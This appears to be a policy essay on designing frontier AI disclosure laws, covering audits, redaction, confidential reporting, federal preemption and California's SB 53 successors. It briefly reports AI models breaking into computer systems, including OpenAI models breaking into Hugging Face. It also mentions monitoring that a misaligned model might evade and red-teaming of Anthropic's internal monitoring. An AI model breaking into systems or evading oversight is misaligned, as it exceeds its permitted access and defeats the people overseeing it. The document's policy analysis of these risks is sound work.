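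Drafters also need to decide what readers should be able to do with the information. Shen and colleagues found that laws on training data often require too little disclosure to achieve the laws' own purposes. For example, people can't tell from a high-level summary of a dataset whether a model was trained on their personal information. They would need a way to query the dataset, which none of the laws in the study provides. Similarly, an expert needs the methods and scores to judge whether a developer properly tested its model's ability to help with biological weapons.

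Specific requirements go out of date. Charnock and colleagues recommend two benchmarks of how well models can automate AI research, but warn that the most capable models may be close to the maximum score on both, which would make the results less informative. An agency can update a list of tests faster than a legislature can. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues include the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California faces in implementing SB 53, and expect the state's early choices to shape how it manages AI risk for years.

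### Audits that reach voluntary claims

Critics of disclosure laws argue that publishing safety information achieves little if nobody checks it. Under SB 53, enforcement depends on media reports, tips from whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The law helps whistleblowers by requiring large developers to give employees an anonymous way to report dangers and violations, as *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains. But an employee still has to notice the problem and be willing to report it.

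Food labels can be inaccurate when regulators don't check them routinely. In 1994 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture later gave up on random sampling, according to Shen and colleagues, and from 1998 to 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. American food producers make hundreds of thousands of claims, but there are only about five frontier AI companies, so a government could check all of them.

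Audits could also increase voluntary disclosure, because a company gains more from a claim that readers believe. Arthur Andersen's former clients issued more forecasts, and more specific ones, after moving to stricter auditors. The Illinois auditor will check whether a developer has followed the law, but an AI audit would have to cover more than compliance to have a similar effect. A legislature could let developers submit optional claims to the auditor and mark them as checked, which would counter both withdrawal and dilution.

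California has begun to build the necessary profession of independent verifiers. SB 813, which takes effect on January 1, creates a voluntary system of independent verification organisations to assess AI models, according to the Office of Senator McNerney, who sponsored the bill. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) requires state officials to publish the criteria for these organisations by May 1, 2027. An earlier version of the bill, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, let a developer show either that it met the legal minimum or that it met "advanced" standards by substantially exceeding it.

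An advanced certificate would let customers recognize a developer that does more than the law requires, even if they have never read the law. But a certificate with only two grades gives little detail, and a developer that has earned the higher grade may see no need to publish the results behind it. The certificate should therefore come with the verifier's report.

Compulsory audits could also displace voluntary ones. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. METR later assessed the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI with the companies' cooperation. Charnock and colleagues describe both projects, neither of which was required by law. A developer that must host a compliance auditor every year may have less staff time for voluntary work like this. The statute could count a published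 voluntary assessment toward the audit requirement if it covered the same subjects.

Who does the checking also matters. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, the organisation that sponsored the Californian bill, called for a competitive market of independent verifiers because AI changes faster than any law, according to a statement published by Capitol Releases. But verifiers who compete for developers' fees have a reason to be lenient. Freedman would make them accountable for real-world outcomes, but catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier could stay in business for years before anyone found out.

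The Institute for Security and Technology points out that because there are so few companies to assess, a government-run service might be faster and more independent than a new private industry. The service would need enough staff to keep up with every release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body, would need more people and better tools to do that.

### A minimum that rises

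If leading developers keep improving their disclosures, a fixed minimum soon falls far below what they disclose. In the experiment by Kocher and colleagues, generous participants cut back noticeably under a low minimum and hardly at all under a higher one. A rising minimum would also make optional items compulsory before developers could drop them.

California already has a weak version of this. The Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53 every year (Governor of California, 2025), but the legislature can ignore them. New York's officials have more power because they may consider additional publication requirements themselves.

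Leading developers may withhold safety information to avoid setting the next legal minimum. Suppose a developer gains 6 a year by publishing a test result that its rivals don't publish, and spends 4 a year producing it. Once the law requires the result from everyone, the developer still spends 4 a year but no longer stands out. If it looks four years ahead and expects the state to adopt the requirement after one year, publishing earns it 2 in the first year and loses it 12 over the next three. If it expects the state to take three years, publishing earns it 6 over those years and loses it 4 in the last, so it publishes.

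A state that waits longer before making a voluntary practice mandatory gets more innovation in disclosure, but developers who lag can go without the practice for longer. The state could instead wait until most developers have adopted it. With only five developers, though, the third to publish would trigger the requirement, so the practice might stop spreading after two. A better method is to have experts decide what the public needs to know, whether or not anyone publishes it yet. A developer then gains nothing by hiding a good idea. There is no direct evidence that AI developers have withheld information to keep its disclosure from becoming mandatory.

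Leaders may also want the minimum to rise. On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had lobbied against the year before. It asked the state to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents, such as breaking into computer systems, during training and testing, and to meet stricter cybersecurity requirements throughout development. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that OpenAI had recently tightened its own safeguards and described the cost and delay to its research as great.

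OpenAI has already paid for these safeguards, so it would benefit if its rivals had to pay too. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells systems for controlling AI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the expense could become a regulatory "moat" around established developers. In the example, if the requirement hurt rivals enough to give the leader an advantage worth 5 a year, the leader would make 1 a year after the law changed instead of losing 4, so it would publish at once and lobby for the rule.

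Kimura added that the protections may also be necessary, and the two points are compatible. OpenAI also had a public-relations reason to make its request, which came a month after its models broke into Hugging Face. But it asked mainly for monitoring and security. Unless the law also made developers publish what their monitoring found, the public would learn very little from the change.

### Common formats and published comparisons

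A common format makes dilution easier to see. AB 2013 requires developers to post information about their training data but doesn't prescribe a form. Shen and colleagues compare this with California's privacy notices, which also lacked a standard form and which one critic called "functionally useless". The European Commission's template for the EU's equivalent rule specifies what developers must disclose and where they must put it.

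California could also create a standard form for system cards and publish a yearly table showing which developers reported, redacted or omitted each item. Similar comparisons seem to have influenced British companies after the carbon-reporting rule. A standard form should also cut the cost of publishing, though mostly after the first year.

A template can limit disclosure if developers complete it and add nothing more. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their proposal, which they stress is incomplete. One remedy is to mark each item as required or optional and leave space for anything else. Customers who don't know the law could then see which developers had gone beyond it. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), SB 53's findings list recognising leading safety practices among the aims of a transparent system. Comparing developers' optional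 items would be an easy way to do this.

A table that counts items also rewards developers for publishing many easy ones. Officials could limit this by asking outside experts to choose a short list of optional items that matter, but the experts' choices would influence what developers test.

### Explaining what has gone

A large developer must justify material changes to the safety framework that California requires, but it can drop anything else it discloses without explanation. A broader rule would require developers to list in each new system card what they had removed since the previous one, and why. This would deter them from withdrawing information. The rule could also require them to report when they replace a number with a general statement or move a promise to another document.

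The developer could still make the change. It could easily explain replacing a test that every model now passes, but it would have more trouble explaining a change made because its lawyers had become nervous. Mandates that let companies explain instead of complying led to more disclosure in the four countries that Ioannou and Serafeim studied, although those companies were explaining omissions of required items, not optional ones.

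The rule may make developers warier of publishing new items. If a developer sees a 30% chance that it will later want to drop an item, and expects criticism of its explanation to do 10 units of harm, the rule adds 3 units to the expected harm from publishing the item. The statute could exempt any item that the developer labels as a trial, for the first two cards in which it appears.

### Limits on redaction

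Redaction lets a developer comply with a detailed rule while telling readers almost nothing. SB 53 requires developers to give reasons for their redactions, but nobody has to check those reasons. American companies redacted their contracts more often after the SEC reduced its checks in 2019, so the threat of review seems to deter redaction.

A stricter rule could require the auditor, who sees the unredacted text, to approve each redaction. Redactions could expire after a year unless the developer showed they were still necessary. The statute could also name a few facts that no developer may redact, such as whether a model crossed a danger threshold and whether the developer released it anyway.

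It is safer to bar developers from redacting a short list of important facts than to make every redaction difficult. A published description of how to get around a safeguard remains useful to attackers for as long as the safeguard is in use. A developer that can't redact a sensitive passage may also leave it out of the original document, and then officials and auditors won't see it either.

### Telling officials or telling the public

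Filing sensitive material with officials instead of publishing it avoids giving it to attackers, and may encourage a company to be more candid. But it also makes it easy for a developer to move information out of its public disclosures, because it can truthfully tell critics that the government has the details.

This choice matters most for models that developers use internally, because outsiders can't test them. Charnock and colleagues count a model as internally used if it works on tasks that shape the developer's own research or systems, such as generating training data or running safety tests, even if the public can use it too. They want developers to report on these models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance.

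For each subject, Charnock and colleagues weigh what outsiders would learn against how rivals or attackers could use it. Publishing the share of computing power that a company gives its internal models would show how fast it is automating its research, but could also push rivals to speed up. A description of the company's monitoring system would reassure readers, but might help an attacker, or a misaligned model, to evade it. Charnock and colleagues usually recommend a short public account and a fuller version for regulators or trusted evaluators. Delaying publication can also help. For example, a developer could tell regulators immediately how an internal model is related to its public ones, and publish this a little later.

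They single out four items as offering significant benefits for little burden:

- which worrying behaviours the company monitors for, and how it plans to respond;
- how its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models;
- what safeguards apply to the internal models;
- what proportion of changes to its training pipeline a human expert reviews, and how.

The company would update its report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of the models changed significantly. A developer could produce the public version by redacting the confidential summaries it already files in California, so most of the cost would come from setting up the process.

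Much of this material seems safe to publish, because some developers have already published similar information. Anthropic has disclosed that its staff reported being about four times as productive with its Mythos Preview model, and OpenAI has described how it monitors the coding agents it uses internally.

The weak point is that Charnock and colleagues let developers decide, for now, what is too sensitive for the public, and a company is likely to label embarrassing facts as sensitive. Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since a written record could later be used against them. But this deters a developer only if someone can discover that the record is false, and they concede that outsiders struggle to verify reports about internal models.

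There are still good arguments for some secrecy, because a law that required companies to disclose everything could leave everyone knowing less. A company that must publish every weakness it finds may not look very hard, a concern that Charnock and colleagues take from METR. Confidential reviews can also make a company less defensive with its reviewers.

Confidential reporting protects the public only if officials use what they receive, and outsiders can't easily tell whether they do. California keeps incident reports confidential but may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The federal government has been more secretive. An executive order in June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. As of early November, the administration was refusing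 to release information about it, The Information reported (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, 2026).

An official check can make a developer's claims more believable, but only if readers know how demanding it was. If a developer announces that the government has tested its model, but the tests are secret, the announcement could replace evidence. Publishing an outline of the methods, and whether the developer changed anything as a result, would give readers some idea of how useful the test was without exposing the model's weaknesses.

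A statute could also require a public version of each confidential filing. It would use the same headings, and under each one the developer would have to give a summary or explain why it hadn't. Officials could publish the number of incident reports from each developer, whereas California's planned annual report will be anonymised. If readers knew that a developer had filed 12 reports and published accounts of two, they would ask about the other ten. A raw count would be unfair to developers with good monitoring, because they find more incidents, so officials should also publish how each incident was discovered.

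In his September order, California Governor Newsom asked for advice on widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of cases in which developers lose control of a model. Under the present rules, developers would report those cases to the state confidentially. OpenAI began voluntarily publishing cases of this kind in the same month, and it might continue, or it might decide that telling the state is enough. If California required developers to publish an account after a fixed delay, OpenAI could not report only to the state.

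### Accepting another regime's rules

Developers that must obey several laws would like to satisfy them all with one set of documents, which could reduce compliance costs and leave more time for voluntary work. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that California's Office of Emergency Services may designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that are substantially similar to SB 53's standards or more rigorous, and developers can then follow those instead.

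The effect on the public depends on what "rigorous" means. A federal regime could demand harder tests than California does but send all the results only to officials, which would make it a stricter safety rule but leave the public with one less document to read. This hardly matters for incident reports, because California already keeps them confidential. If a state extended the same approach to frameworks and reports on new models, it should accept another regime only for items that the regime also makes public. For instance, a state that treated compliance with the EU Code as sufficient would replace a firm duty to publish with a conditional one.

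### Federal preemption

Preemption is more drastic, because a federal law would stop states from requiring more. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from the summer of 2026, raised this issue most directly. It would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, according to ArcaMax. The draft would also have overridden, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

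Bullock (2026) argues in *Congress Should Do Something* that the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety is harmful on balance because of its sweeping preemption. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, told ArcaMax that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts".

Preemption would stop states from requiring disclosure above the minimum, though companies could still publish whatever they liked. In practice, it could also reduce voluntary disclosure. If New York could not add publication requirements for three years, a developer would have less reason to publish material that makes such requirements look unnecessary. The threat of new requirements would return as the three years ran out, so voluntary disclosure might dip and then recover.

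A national law could still leave the public better informed if it were strong enough. A federal audit requirement, for example, would go further than SB 53 and protect people in states that would never have passed their own law. Americans for Responsible Innovation opposes using SB 53 as the national standard because it lacks such checks.

The push for preemption has since weakened. On July 23, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the draft's frontier oversight provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. The bill would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

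By December 4, Congress had before it three major frontier AI proposals, including a revised FRONTIER Act that sets no binding federal safety standards, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None had become law, and none would override stronger state laws. Newsom has urged Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

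### California's next law

California is considering changes that would go well beyond disclosure. Newsom's September order asked for advice on placing independent verifiers inside large developers' laboratories to check the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that SB 53 requires. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), published on November 18, presents the recommendations that the state, rather than the companies, should set baseline safety standards and that models should be independently tested throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order the shutdown of a dangerous model and limit the use of AI to design its own successors.

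Under SB 53, a developer takes on more legal risk by promising more in its framework. If the state set the binding standards, a developer couldn't reduce its risk by promising less than they require. But it might then publish only a statement that it meets them, and readers would no longer learn at what point the company itself considers a model dangerous. The law should therefore keep SB 53's requirement that each developer publish its own thresholds.

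These proposals are not yet law. Newsom said on December 1 that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations, and that he would issue an order the following week to help state agencies prepare (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). His successor, Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, will probably decide whether to call a special legislative session. Becerra has promised independent verification and "full incident reporting", but Wolffe doesn't say whether the public would see the reports.

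### The burden on smaller developers

Many of these rules have fixed costs, which take up a larger share of a small company's revenue. If a detailed report and audit cost $2 million a year, that is 0.4% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million and 20% for one that earns $10 million. OpenAI made this argument against state regulation in 2025, telling Newsom that early-stage teams often can't absorb costs that large firms can. Kimura made the same objection to OpenAI's proposal a year later.

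SB 53 avoids most of the problem by exempting smaller companies from its main duties. Its sponsors raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million while the bill was before the legislature, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The November recommendations would remove some of that protection because they call for baseline standards that all AI companies must follow.

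Exempting small developers from every duty would be risky, because a company with little revenue can still train a dangerous model. A legislature could instead require any developer above the computing threshold to complete the standard form and explain what it had dropped, which takes little time once the tests exist. Only large developers would have to pay for annual audits, while the state could pay to check a few of the smaller ones at random each year.
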